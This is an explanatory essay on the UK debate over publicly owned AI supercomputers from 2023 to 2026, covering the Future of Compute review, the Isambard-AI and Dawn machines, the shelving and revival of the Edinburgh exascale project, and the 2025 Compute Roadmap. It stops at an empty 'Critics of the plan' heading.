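# The UK debate over sovereign AI compute, 2023 to 2026

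## 2023: the case for public AI supercomputers

The UK debate over sovereign AI compute is about whether the state should own large AI supercomputers or leave them to private companies. It took shape in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, when two former party leaders and a panel of government advisers called for public supercomputers. Ministers have since built part of what the advisers wanted, cancelled part of it, and then revived some of what they had cancelled.

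The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023) uses "compute" to mean processing power assembled at scale, with its memory, storage and network, for tasks beyond everyday computers. AI needs a particular kind of compute because training a neural network, the type of program behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, adjusting them slightly and multiplying again. An ordinary processor handles all sorts of tasks, a few at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for video games, does thousands of simple multiplications at once. This makes GPUs orders of magnitude faster for AI work. GPUs and rival chips for the same job are also called accelerators.

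A country can get AI computing capacity in three ways. The state can buy a supercomputer and decide who uses it. It can attract private data centres, which brings investment and puts the buildings under its own law but lets the owners choose their customers. Or its researchers and companies can rent time on machines abroad, which is quick and requires no construction, but the supplier or the supplier's government can end their access. "Sovereign AI compute" means capacity that the state owns or allocates, though the government did not write down this definition until 2025. It includes machines that the state rents and shares out time on.

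### Exascale and AI exaFLOPS

Engineers measure a computer's speed in flops, or floating point operations per second, where one operation is roughly a single addition or multiplication. An exascale machine performs at least 10^18 operations a second, by convention on 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant digits. Simulations of the weather or a jet engine need that precision because small rounding errors add up over millions of steps. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers, of 16 bits or fewer, and a GPU can perform far more operations a second on these. One "AI exaFLOPS" is 10^18 operations a second at this lower precision.

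The same machine can therefore have two very different scores. Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer, reached 175 petaflops (a petaflop is 10^15 calculations a second) on the high-precision test behind the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The UK government's review also lists it as having 10 exaflops "of AI performance", 57 times as much. Leonardo has about 14,000 GPUs, so this works out to about 12 trillion calculations a second per GPU on the first measure and 700 trillion on the second. Most of the gap comes from the difference in precision, and some comes from comparing a measured result with a theoretical maximum. A government announcement of 10 AI exaflops therefore does not mean the machine is exascale, a term that refers to high-precision performance.

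### What the advisers asked for

The most far-reaching demand came in February 2023 from Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, in a paper for Blair's think tank, the Tony Blair Institute. *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) called for the government to lead the development of "sovereign general-purpose AI systems", meaning large models like ChatGPT, under British control, on which public services could run. The state would start by buying from a consortium of British AI firms while setting up an elite public research effort modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind. The paper proposed supercomputers as the means to do this. Some of their capacity would go to researchers in universities and the public sector, and some would be reserved for sovereign language models, with government departments bidding to an expert board for time.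 The paper gave no figures for the machines and asked ministers to implement the Future of Compute review in full, though the review had not yet been published.

Rishi Sunak had launched that review as Chancellor, and the UK government announced it at London Tech Week in June 2022. Its chair, Zoubin Ghahramani, was a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, which sells cloud computing and designs its own AI chips. Another of the five panel members was a dean at the University of Edinburgh, which was later chosen as the site for the exascale machine.

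The panel reported in March 2023. Its most repeated finding was that the UK held 1.3% of global compute capacity and had no system in the world's top 25. In 2005 only the United States had been clearly ahead of Britain and Japan, but by November 2022 Britain ranked tenth. Its best public machine, ARCHER2, was 56 times less powerful than Frontier, the American exascale system. The 1.3% is a share of the combined performance of the Top500 list, which measures high-precision speed and omits machines that their owners never entered. The report's GPU count is more relevant to AI. British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, then a standard chip for training large models. Leonardo alone had 14,000, and Meta had used 21,400 in 2022.

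The panel argued that taxpayers should close the gap because the cost and risk of such machines deter private investors, so the market alone would supply too few of them. This argument is strong for a machine that serves open science, because no single company can capture the results, but it is weaker for AI. The panel's own figures show private companies buying or leasing tens of thousands of GPUs, apparently undeterred. People outside those companies lacked access, which a state can provide by buying machines or by paying for time on someone else's.

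The UK government's review recommended both an exascale machine and a separate stock of AI chips. The first phase of the exascale machine would provide at least 250 petaflops immediately. The second, on compatible hardware, would reach a full exaflop by 2026 and within two years of the first. Splitting the purchase would give scientists time to rewrite their programs, many of which could not yet use accelerators, and would spare the state some of the risk of early adoption. The panel also wanted an AI Research Resource with at least 3,000 top-grade accelerators by the summer of 2023. It justified the number partly by comparison with BLOOM, an open language model that French researchers had trained on 384 A100s over four months. In theory, 3,000 such chips could repeat the job in about two weeks. The panel also asked for a ten-year vision in 2023 and a roadmap for delivering it by spring 2024.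 The roadmap came out in July 2025, according to the science department's chronology in DSIT (2026).

Three months after the review, the Tony Blair Institute judged these numbers far too small. A second joint report from Blair and Hague appeared in June 2023, with the same main title as the first but covering only AI. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) called for 30,000 accelerators instead of the panel's 3,000, a figure it put at a tenth of what OpenAI had used to train one model. It also called for exascale capacity within a year, because a machine delivered in 2026 would let the whole British state train roughly one model on the scale of GPT-4, four years after OpenAI did. Suppliers had told the panel that an exascale system takes about 18 months to build once the contract is signed, so nobody could have met the new deadline by building one. The report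 allowed for this by adding that the state should rent "if necessary", so on its timetable the first sovereign compute would have been rented.

The same report proposed a national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to test and interpret the most advanced AI models and find ways to control them. The laboratory would try to understand frontier AI without advancing it, and would eventually become the "brain" of an AI regulator, first British and then international. As a guide to the possible cost, the report cited DeepMind, which had been spending about £1 billion a year.

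The institute's largest known backer is Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle, which sells cloud computing. The New Statesman found that Ellison's foundation had donated or pledged at least £257 million to the institute since 2021. Benedict Macon-Cooney, the institute's chief policy strategist and the first-named author of the June report, has denied any conflict of interest and said that donations are ringfenced, according to the Brazilian investigative outlet Agência Pública. Oracle's interest fits only some of the proposals. A state that owns its machines has less need to rent Oracle's, but the cloud credits and rented exascale time in the June report are the kind of thing Oracle sells.

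### Four arguments and what each would buy

Advocates tended to combine their reasons for public AI supercomputers, but a government that accepted only one of those reasons would buy something different.

Of the arguments for public AI supercomputers, research access has the most evidence. The UK government's review found that public machines were full or oversubscribed. It described researchers from Imperial College London and DeepMind who needed 850,000 GPU-hours for a problem in quantum chemistry and got them on a German supercomputer. This project would have occupied every A100 in Britain's public machines for about five weeks. Commercial cloud was too expensive for the researchers, and the links between its chips were too slow. Such cases support building a large pool of GPUs that academics can use for free, with fast connections between the chips. They don't by themselves require a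 single flagship machine, and they give no reason to train a national chatbot.

The growth argument rests mostly on forecasts. The panel cited £466 million of spending on research supercomputers, forecast to return between £3 billion and £9.1 billion, and a £1.2 billion weather supercomputer for the Met Office, forecast to bring £13.7 billion in benefits. These machines are mainly for simulation. The third example, Cambridge-1, belonged to Nvidia, so it could at most show the value of compute, not of public ownership. The panel also reported that most businesses that use compute don't need the most powerful systems, and that almost all AI companies use commercial cloud. If growth is the aim, then training, technical help for small firms and cheaper cloud time look like better buys than an exascale machine, and private data centres might do as well as public ones.

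Blair and Hague were mainly concerned about security of supply. They thought it a risk to national security and competitiveness for Britain to become "entirely dependent on external providers". British scientists could still use several EU supercomputers in 2023, but most of those were due to retire by 2027, and after Brexit the UK had no direct right to use their successors. This argument most clearly supports ownership, or at least capacity that no foreign supplier can withdraw. But owning a supercomputer would not end the dependence, because a British machine full of American chips still relies on an external provider when it needs replacing every five to seven years. Macon-Cooney and colleagues recognised this and asked for an external report on whether the state should subsidise chip-making at home.

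The last argument concerns the state's capacity to examine AI models. A group of AI-governance researchers argued in their evidence to the panel, *Future of compute review*, that academics with enough compute could scrutinise commercial models independently and would have different incentives from the companies. They also described compute as a lever for government, because it is easier to track than data, algorithms or talent: it is easy to quantify and comes from few suppliers. A state that monitors who uses very large amounts of compute would therefore learn where the riskiest work is happening.

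The panel took up the first half of this and mostly passed over the second. *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* (Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, 2023), written by five researchers, one of them at OpenAI, welcomed the AI Research Resource but called the review a missed opportunity. It called for companies to report very large training runs and for cloud providers to check the identity of their biggest AI customers. It also proposed stricter conditions for users of the public machines who asked for more compute, an idea that Heim and Anderljung had already put to the panel in *Future of Compute Review* (2022), on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. The 2023 response also argued that if the aim is to let academics inspect frontier models, giving them access to models that companies have already trained may be more direct than buying chips. Inspection takes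 some compute, but much less than training. On this argument, the state needs a modest machine, expert staff and a right of access to companies' models, which is closer to Sentinel than to 30,000 accelerators.

### The early objection, and the money

An early 2024 essay for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, questioned the purpose of the whole effort. It argued that British policy had long treated AI as an arms race in which the country must place well, and judged success by growth in start-ups and investment. Governments, it said, rarely explained what kind of AI industry would benefit the public or how. It argued that the race offers "a fantasy of independence" that hides a deeper reliance on American money and infrastructure. The language of the time supports some of this criticism. The panel repeatedly justified its proposals by Britain's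 ambition to be a "Science and Technology Superpower", and it would have opened the large allocations of AI compute to any UK entity, research or commercial, without saying which public problems should come first.

The advocates could fairly have replied that a state can set the terms of use for a machine it owns, but not for a private data centre, and can give time to brain imaging or safety testing that no company would fund. They could also have cited the essay's own observation that DeepMind gave access to compute as a reason for selling itself to Google in 2014. A public alternative on the right scale would have weakened one pressure to sell. But this argument only works if somebody sets those terms, and the 2023 proposals were much more precise about the number of chips than about who should get them and for what. The essay did not oppose public compute as such, and even called the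 2023 announcements "relatively conservative in global terms".

Those announcements began in March 2023, when the government responded to the panel by promising about £900 million. Macon-Cooney and colleagues describe it as money for an exascale supercomputer, a step in the right direction but too small. The exascale plan had no funding until then. Frontier had cost about $600 million, so the sum was plausible for a machine of that class. The government also committed to the AI Research Resource, according to the trade body techUK's *Spending Review 2025*.

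## 2023 to 2024: two machines built and one cancelled

By the summer of 2023 ministers had promised an AI Research Resource (AIRR) but had no site for it. In July officials asked Britain's supercomputing centres whether any could house a large AI machine within twelve months, far faster than usual. The University of Bristol could, because it was already installing a smaller supercomputer, Isambard 3, at a science park on the edge of the city and had space and up to 5 megawatts of power there.

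*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) gives an insiders' account of the project. The university first proposed 3,000 GPUs, the number the Future of Compute panel had asked for. The science department (DSIT) phoned on 18 August and, after a few weeks of talks, asked for the largest machine that 5 megawatts could run. Ministers announced Isambard-AI on 13 September. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American manufacturer, won the contract in mid-October and worked with Nvidia to fit 5,448 GPUs within the power limit. Each sits in a GH200 "superchip", which joins an Nvidia H100 GPU to an ordinary processor.

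On 1 November, the first day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, ministers tripled the AIRR's budget from £100 million to £300 million. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* assigned £225 million of this to Bristol, added a second machine in Cambridge called Dawn, and promised that researchers could use both from summer 2024. The Frontier AI Taskforce, the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, would have priority access, which partly met the 2023 demand for the state to have its own computers to examine AI models.

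### A supercomputer in a car park

Large data centres are slow to build because the work is done in sequence: planning permission, the building, power and cooling, and finally the computer. Bristol bought its data centre as prefabricated modules, so HPE could make and test the equipment while contractors prepared a concrete base in a car park. Planning permission was also faster at the science park, taking eight weeks compared with at least six months in the city centre.

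Site work began in the last week of November 2023. The first module arrived in parts by truck on 11 March 2024. Workers put it together in 24 hours and started installing the computers the next day. On 26 March they switched on the first 168 GPUs and successfully repeated the factory tests.

Liquid cooling made the rest of the machine small enough for the site. The main system had to fit more than 5,000 GPUs, along with their transformers, pumps and chillers, into about 550 square metres. Each GPU can draw over 600 watts, nearly all of which becomes heat. In Isambard-AI, liquid runs through cold plates on the chips and carries the heat out of the cabinet, so the chips can sit much closer together than with fans. Each of HPE's unusually large cabinets holds 440 GPUs, while a cabinet in Nvidia's own design for cloud data centres holds 32.

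The cooling loop also works with water as warm as 32°C, so the designers estimate that the chillers can stay off about 98% of the time in Bristol's mild climate. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* puts the extra energy for cooling at about 6% of what the computer itself uses, compared with 90% to 100% for traditional air-cooled machines. At a site with a fixed power supply, electricity saved on cooling can run more chips.

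The two-week installation in March 2024 covered only 3% of the GPUs. In April, McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected the other 5,280 to be working by the end of the year. A few early users began pilot projects on the first 168 GPUs in late 2024, but the main system was not installed until early 2025. Ministers formally launched it on 17 July, and regular users started in August. Isambard-AI was about a year later than ministers had promised. It was still quick for a supercomputer of its size, taking just under two years from announcement to full use, compared with the three to five years that the university describes as typical.

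### Dawn

Cambridge was faster because it needed no new building. Dawn went into a ten-year-old university data centre whose racks already had water-cooled doors. Dell supplied 256 servers containing 1,024 Intel GPUs, and StackHPC, a small British company, provided the software researchers use to access Dawn. The university officially launched Dawn in February 2024, three months after the announcement, but the Bristol team did not expect full service until later that year.

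The choice of Intel was deliberate. Paul Calleja, who runs research computing at Cambridge, argued that Britain should spend two-thirds of its hardware money on the market leader, Nvidia, and one-third on building up competitors, for the sake of price, delivery times and security. He also thought Nvidia's software locked users in. According to *Breaking Dawn*, a report from the site by the trade magazine Data Center Dynamics, Intel and Dell had offered to pay for the whole of this first phase, which must have made it easier to choose Intel.

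Intel and the university called Dawn the UK's fastest AI supercomputer, but outsiders could not check the claim because Intel had published no low-precision figures when the magazine visited. Dawn scored 19.46 petaflops on the 64-bit test, according to TOP500, about the same as ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh that Dawn was supposed to outperform for AI. Calleja hoped for a second phase ten times as powerful before the end of 2024.

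### Two speeds and several prices

Isambard-AI is rated at over 21 AI exaFLOPS at 8-bit precision, roughly the chip's peak of 4 petaflops multiplied by the machine's 5,448 chips. At 64-bit precision, the designers expected over 250 petaflops, and the university now gives a figure of around 200. The 8-bit figure is therefore about 85 to 105 times the 64-bit figure. By the 64-bit convention, Isambard-AI has a fifth to a quarter of the speed of an exascale machine.

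Ministers used both measures in the same announcement. They called Isambard-AI ten times faster than Britain's fastest machine, based on its 200 petaflops against ARCHER2's 20. They also said the AIRR would multiply public AI capacity by thirty, based on a comparison of AI hardware. The manufacturer's own announcement, Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *UK Government invests £225m to create UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* (2023), wrongly converts 21 quintillion operations a second to "1.3 billion billion" instead of 21 billion billion.

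The published costs look inconsistent mainly because they cover different things. The £300 million announced in November was for the first phase of the AIRR across both Bristol and Cambridge, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. (UKRI, UK Research and Innovation, is the public body that distributes most of the state's research money.) Isambard-AI's £225 million came out of that sum, leaving £75 million for everything else, including whatever the state paid towards Dawn.

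McIntosh-Smith and colleagues also arrive at £300 million, but for Isambard-AI alone. They put the hardware, modules and cooling plant at over £200 million, which fits the government's £225 million, and five or six years of electricity and staff bring their total to over £300 million. Running the machine over its life therefore costs very roughly £100 million. UKRI's later AI strategy also mentions £250 million in connection with the AIRR, but that figure is a ceiling on spending to expand cloud capacity and is unrelated to the price of the first two machines.

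### Edinburgh, promised and shelved

The exascale machine was a separate project, meant for scientific simulation as well as AI. On 9 October 2023 the government named the University of Edinburgh as its preferred site. *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing* (2023), from EPCC, the university's supercomputing centre, said the machine would be 50 times faster than any in Britain, which works out at one exaflop based on ARCHER2's speed. Installation was due to start in 2025. A £31 million wing to house it had already been built under a regional investment deal for Edinburgh and the south-east of Scotland.

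EPCC's announcement gives only a combined figure, the "around £900 million" that the Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, had promised in March for the exascale machine and the AIRR. The £800 million later widely quoted for the exascale machine is that sum minus the AIRR's original £100 million.

In his Autumn Statement that November, Hunt announced another £500 million for AI compute over two years. BBC News' *£500m for AI 'innovation centres' announced by chancellor* quoted him as saying that this followed "the success of the supercomputing centres in Edinburgh and Bristol". Edinburgh had run national supercomputers for three decades, but its exascale machine had not yet been bought, and contractors in Bristol were just starting the concrete work.

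Labour won the election of July 2024. On 29 July the new Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, told Parliament that the Conservatives had left a £22 billion shortfall in the public finances. At the end of that week, BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported that the government had shelved both the £800 million for Edinburgh and a further £500 million for the AIRR. The AIRR's first £300 million survived because the department had already distributed it, according to Computer Weekly's *Labour axes £1.3bn AI funding promised by the Conservatives*. Bristol and Cambridge kept their machines, but Dawn's tenfold second phase lost its most likely source of money, since Data Center Dynamics had expected the £500 million to pay for it.

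### Was the money ever there?

DSIT defended the cancellation by saying that the previous government had promised the £1.3 billion but never put it in the department's budget. Peter Kyle, the new science secretary, went further in November 2024, telling the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that he had cut nothing because the programme "did not exist in the first place" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024). He added that nobody had been able to show him any document from his department confirming the funding.

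The Treasury sets each department's spending limits for several years at a time in a spending review, and Parliament votes the money annually. Between reviews, a chancellor can announce a project without raising the limit of the department that will pay for it. The department must then take the money from its other programmes or hope that the next review provides it. The limits in force in 2023 ran only to March 2025. Installation in Edinburgh was not due to start until 2025, so most of the bill would probably have fallen in years for which DSIT had no budget.

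Kyle's account of the money seems to be right, and some of his critics had suspected as much. John Womersley, a former head of one of the research councils who was advising the University of Edinburgh, said in Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation ‘is science’s HS2 moment’* (2024) that people at the university "knew this wasn't nailed down" but thought it would probably go ahead. Andrew Griffith, the Conservatives' science spokesman, replied that officials had expected DSIT to underspend its budget that year. One year's underspend might have covered some early bills, but it could not pay for a machine that the state would buy and run over many years.

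Kyle had less support for his suggestion that ministers had only talked about such projects. The 2023 Budget document described both the exascale machine and the AIRR. When DSIT chose Edinburgh, Kyle's predecessor Michelle Donelan called the machine a "UK government funded exascale computer", a phrase reproduced in WiredGov's *Game-changing exascale computer planned for Edinburgh*. Neither statement is a budget allocation, but a university that read them had good reason to think that the government meant to pay, and it could not check the Treasury's accounts.

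Even if the Edinburgh machine was unfunded, whether the government should have found the money is a separate question. Kyle told the peers that he could cut £1.3 billion from the rest of his budget, carry on with the "smoke and mirrors", or look for new money, which he said was not there. Yet a week before he spoke, the Budget had raised his department's research funding by 8.5% in real terms, an increase he presented as protection for basic research. Giving that research priority over the machine was defensible, since Edinburgh would have taken a large share of the new money. The government made the opposite choice in June 2025, when it revived the machine with £750 million.

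### The cost of stopping and starting

The most substantial criticism came from Peter Coveney, who simulates blood flow on supercomputers at University College London, and Roger Highfield of the Science Museum. In *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* (2024), they agreed that the plans had been underfunded and blamed both governments. They pointed out that the United States, Germany, Japan and others had spent more than a decade preparing for exascale computing, while Britain had announced a machine one year and dropped it the next.

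The cancellation delayed the project and damaged trust, though the damage to trust is harder to measure. In May 2025 Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, told an audience that there was still no news of the project, according to slides published by the Foundation for Science and Technology. By then the government had extended the life of ARCHER2 to November 2026, and the United States had three exascale machines. Womersley compared the decision to Rishi Sunak's cancellation of the northern leg of the HS2 railway and thought it showed scientists that the Treasury was in charge. The trade body techUK, which had praised the Edinburgh announcement for its "long-term thinking", asked in August 2024 for new proposals "quickly". Its director of technology, Sue Daley, had sat on the panel that recommended an exascale machine, so she was partly defending her own advice.

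Hardly anyone in this debate wanted the state to leave supercomputing to private companies. Coveney and Highfield came closest to discussing this option, and they rejected commercial cloud as too weak for the biggest simulations, too expensive and a risk to confidential data. The disagreement was over what kind of public machine to buy. Coveney and Highfield complained that the last government had kept simulation researchers at a distance from Isambard-AI, although its GPUs would suit their work well. Calleja, whose centre stood to gain from more spending on AI, suspected that exascale machines were "yesterday's solution to tomorrow's problem", because a trained AI model can sometimes replace a brute-force simulation.

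Womersley's view carries some weight because he was advising the university that had just lost the machine. He said that for every problem that needs an exascale computer, there are ten that need a tenth of its power and a hundred that need a hundredth, so a country should not put too much of its money into the largest systems. That is an argument for several smaller public machines, and it would have been a respectable reason for reconsidering Edinburgh, but ministers did not use it. Kyle promised the peers that his own plans would be "fully costed, fully funded", and said he was waiting for the AI action plan that the government had commissioned in July from Matt Clifford, a technology investor.

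## 2025: the twentyfold target and the return of Edinburgh

In the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which DSIT published on 13 January 2025, Matt Clifford argued that the UK needed both public and private compute, each for a different purpose.

The plan describes sovereign AI compute as "owned and/or allocated by the public sector". The state can direct it quickly to national priorities: research with a public mission, training time for academics and start-ups, and critical services when the market is disrupted. Domestic compute is based in the UK, but private companies own and run it. Clifford wanted it for jobs, investment and economic security, and looked to private and foreign investors to fund it. International compute belongs to friendly countries, which share it in return for similar access to UK compute. It gives researchers kinds of machine that the UK lacks. Clifford expected sovereign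 compute to be the smallest of the three, and said there was no precise way to set the proportions.

For the sovereign part, Clifford did set a target. The AIRR should grow at least twentyfold by 2030, starting within six months, which would allow it to train several AI models a year. Most of the reasoning is in two footnotes. In one, he assumes that AI's need for compute will keep growing fourfold a year. In the other, he assumes that by 2030 each pound spent on GPUs will buy eight times as much computing, and that the same work will take a quarter of the power. Twenty times the capacity would then cost about two and a half times the first phase's £300 million, or £750 million. Clifford described the expansion as a need to "run to stand still", but on his own assumption the AIRR would fall behind, because the need for compute would grow about a thousandfold in five years and a twentyfold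 increase would cover only a little over two years of that growth.

Clifford also thought compute spread thinly achieves little. He wanted a few "AIRR programme directors" with wide autonomy to give large amounts of compute to promising projects, in the style of DARPA, the American defence research agency.

DSIT agreed to all six of Clifford's recommendations on compute in its response, published the same day under the same title. It promised a new supercomputer that would at least double the AIRR, with a site and suppliers to be chosen in 2025, but gave no budget for it. Clifford had asked for a long-term plan backed by a ten-year investment commitment, but ministers promised only a ten-year roadmap. In March, the UK government published *Expanding the AI Research Resource* (2025), a notice asking companies how they could help meet the target.

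### Edinburgh returns

Clifford's review did not cover computing for purposes other than AI, except to note that the case for an exascale machine was well established and that the government should settle the matter as soon as possible. According to Parsons, in *A new national supercomputer for Edinburgh*, academics, industry leaders and public research institutes spent a year lobbying DSIT for the machine.

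In June, Keir Starmer, the prime minister, announced £1 billion for the AIRR at the opening of London Tech Week. The Spending Review on 11 June allocated up to £750 million for Edinburgh, according to the UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment*. Both sums were part of a spending review, unlike the promises of 2023.

Two different totals of £2 billion then appeared. Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* reported a Treasury figure of £2 billion for carrying out Clifford's whole plan, with the Edinburgh money listed alongside it. The "up to £2 billion" in the government's later roadmap is for public compute alone and includes Edinburgh. Both totals include the AIRR's £1 billion, so adding them would count it twice.

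Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with £750m funding pledge* called the revived machine "a very similar initiative" to the one ministers had cancelled ten months earlier. The new budget is "up to" £750 million, at least £50 million less than the £800 million usually quoted for the old one. Officials said they would still have to check that the machine's size was good value for money. Parsons, who will run the machine, says the budget also has to cover electricity, staff and the last parts of the data centre, though many manufacturers assumed it was all for the computer.

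The purpose has hardly changed, which is awkward for the government. In 2024 an unnamed senior government source told the Financial Times that the Edinburgh project was too focused on "traditional computing projects such as scientific simulations", a remark The Herald repeated. The revived machine will serve both simulation and AI, but the University of Edinburgh's *Powering the UK's next wave of discovery* describes its work mainly as modelling and simulation. Parsons has a good answer to the suggestion that AI makes such machines obsolete. He argues that an AI model can imitate a simulation but cannot predict new behaviour without new, physically correct data, which simulations produce. Even AI weather models, which have succeeded at short-term forecasts, will need regular retuning against physics-based ones. In an interview, *Professor Mark Parsons* (Claridge, 2025), he also gave the example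 of a ten-year project with Rolls-Royce to model a whole gas turbine engine, for which ARCHER2 is too slow and has too little memory.

Official descriptions of the new machine no longer used the word "exascale". In 2023 EPCC had announced the UK's first exascale system. In 2025 ministers promised the UK's most powerful supercomputer, with a projected capacity that would put it among the top five "of today". In mid-2025 the only exascale machines in the Top500 ranking were the three American ones, so a machine could be in the top five without being exascale. The new computer is due in 2027, so its rank will also depend on what other countries have built by then. The university nevertheless expects it to be about 50 times as powerful as ARCHER2, the same multiple as for the machine planned in 2023. The Stack puts ARCHER2's theoretical peak at 28 petaflops, which would make the new machine's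 peak about 1.4 exaflops.

Parsons expected the new Edinburgh supercomputer to launch formally in the summer of 2027, after new processors become available early that year. ARCHER2 was due to close in November 2026, so on those dates the country would have no national machine for simulation for more than six months.

### The Compute Roadmap

In July the government published the long-term plan that Clifford had asked for. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) defined the twentyfold target as an increase from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030. About £250 million would go on AI compute in the first phase and about £750 million from 2027, with annual spending rising to over £300 million in 2029. Later funding depended on the next spending review, so the ten-year commitment had shrunk to about five years.

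The state will own only part of the new capacity. Dedicated supercomputers remain at the core, mainly for training, because thousands of chips working on one model have to exchange data constantly. DSIT plans to rent cloud capacity for sudden peaks in demand and for inference, which means running a trained model. It also wants private partners to design, build and "potentially operate" new supercomputers, and it has reserved some capacity for unusual chips from new suppliers.

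DSIT divided the AIRR's capacity into tracks. Universities, public bodies and companies can apply to a general track for short projects. Themed competitions will award longer allocations in fields such as fusion, materials, medicine and quantum technology. The AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Sovereign AI Unit each get a guaranteed allocation and decide for themselves how to use it. This is the closest the roadmap comes to Clifford's idea of programme directors, whom the chapter on allocation does not mention. The guarantee matters most for AISI, which will use its allocation to test advanced models and would otherwise have to compete for time or depend on the companies whose models it examines. The Sovereign AI Unit, which has up to £500 million to invest, will pass its allocation on to companies and projects that it sponsors. DSIT did not publish each track's share, but it described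 the general principle as "inclusivity, but not equality".

### Owned, rented and privately run

Whether rented capacity is sovereign depends on which 2025 definition one uses. Clifford's "owned and/or allocated" covers any computer whose time the state allocates, even one abroad. The roadmap defines sovereignty as the ability to act independently "where it matters most", and calls for capacity in the UK that is not just rented from overseas. DSIT's (2025) accompanying evidence paper counts hardware in the UK that the government owns or directly controls, and expressly includes space rented in British data centres. Capacity that the state both rents in the UK and allocates therefore fits all three definitions.

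Renting is good enough for most research. A biologist with 10,000 GPU-hours to use has little reason to care who owns the chips. Renting also lowers the risk of buying the wrong hardware. Some experts now think ARCHER2 was the "wrong bet" because it has no GPUs, according to *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study of public compute written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches the social effects of AI.

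Clifford's case of a disrupted market is harder. If chips become scarce, an owner can keep using its machine, but a tenant's access depends on the length of the lease, the price at renewal and whether the supplier can put other customers first. Davies and Vipra conclude that vouchers for commercial cloud cannot bring sovereignty on their own, because they do not reduce dependence on suppliers. The roadmap requires partnerships with private operators to preserve "strategic control", but does not specify contract terms that would secure it. Until such terms exist, privately run capacity is sovereign mainly in that the government chooses who uses it.

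The roadmap stretches the idea further by listing AI Growth Zones, whose data centres will be private, among the programmes that deliver sovereignty. Under Clifford's scheme, these data centres count as domestic compute, and the state has no general right to allocate their capacity.

### The target in numbers

Growing twentyfold in five years means growing by about 82% a year. The number of chips this requires depends on their speed and on the numerical precision used, which the roadmap does not specify. Each chip in Isambard-AI is rated at roughly 3.9 petaFLOPS, so 420 AI exaFLOPS is equivalent to about 109,000 of them. DSIT's evidence paper puts the past improvement in chip performance at 31% a year, or nearly fourfold over five years. At that rate, about 28,000 chips made in 2030 would be enough. Chips that can work with 4-bit numbers typically perform about twice as many operations on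 them as on 8-bit ones, so switching to the lower precision would reduce the number to about 14,000.

The increase is small by the standards of the most advanced AI. DSIT expects demand for compute at the frontier to rise 10,000 times by the end of the decade. If it does, an AIRR that grows twentyfold will be 500 times smaller relative to that demand than it is now. At Clifford's slower rate of fourfold growth a year, it will be about 50 times smaller. Individual companies already have more compute than the UK is aiming for. Under one 2026 agreement, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, can use 220,000 Nvidia chips, about 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has and twice the 109,000 that would meet the 2030 target.

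This rules out a public rival to the leading AI companies, but the planned capacity would still support a great deal of useful research, including most work on specialised scientific models. The evidence paper counts 165 models released in 2024 that each took more than 10^23 operations to train. If Isambard-AI ran at a tenth of its rated speed, a cautious assumption, it would perform 10^23 operations in about 13 hours. On the same assumption, the AIRR of 2030 would take 40 minutes.

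The official justification for the number twenty is weaker. DSIT says it based the target on a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that the public sector's demand for AI compute would rise up to 22-fold between 2024 and 2030. Healthcare accounts for most of this, mainly through inference. But Clifford had proposed the same multiple six months earlier for research and model training. According to the evidence paper, if hospitals and government departments used the AIRR, they would take up nearly all of it in the high forecast, leaving little for the scientists and start-ups it is supposed to serve.

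The forecast also makes an odd conversion between power and computing, treating 420 exaFLOPS as equivalent to 200 megawatts. The same capacity would need about 100 megawatts at Isambard-AI's efficiency, and only 25 on Clifford's assumption about future chips. If the public sector needs 200 megawatts of 2030 hardware, the target is about eight times too low. DSIT calls the modelling preliminary, and it seems safer to treat twentyfold as a round number that the Treasury could afford.

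### The private route

The roadmap says public machines will make up "only a small share" of the country's compute. McKinsey's middle forecast for private demand in 2030 is 12,000 exaFLOPS, and the AIRR's 420 would equal 3.5% of that. DSIT counted £44 billion of private investment in AI data centres over the previous twelve months, about forty times the AIRR's new budget. It estimated that the UK would need at least 6GW of AI-suitable data centre capacity by 2030, three times its total data centre capacity in 2025.

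AI Growth Zones are the government's main means of getting there. Data centre developers can wait years for planning permission and a large grid connection, and the government helps with both inside a zone. It wanted several sites able to supply at least 500 megawatts by 2030 and one to exceed a gigawatt, 200 times the power available to Isambard-AI. The first zone was to be at Culham in Oxfordshire, the headquarters of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, starting at 100 megawatts. Ministers hoped that the private partner there would also set aside secure capacity for the public sector. By January 2026 they had designated five zones, according to the government's report on the plan's first year.

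Investors have reasons to build elsewhere. British power cost about four times as much as American power in 2023, and projects take over two years, largely because of planning delays. Based on projects known in 2025, McKinsey expected total supply of 3.3GW in 2030. The evidence paper warns of a shortfall of up to 5GW, but that figure uses the highest forecast of demand. The scenario McKinsey thought most likely gives a gap of 3GW.

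DSIT argues that the zones will ensure the UK is "not reliant on overseas providers", but its own evidence paper notes that the big global cloud companies tend to import their equipment and staff, and that data centres in the UK could still allow foreign access to sensitive information. Locating a data centre in the UK protects users from some risks, such as slow connections and foreign planning or energy policy, but not from foreign access.

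### Critics of the plan

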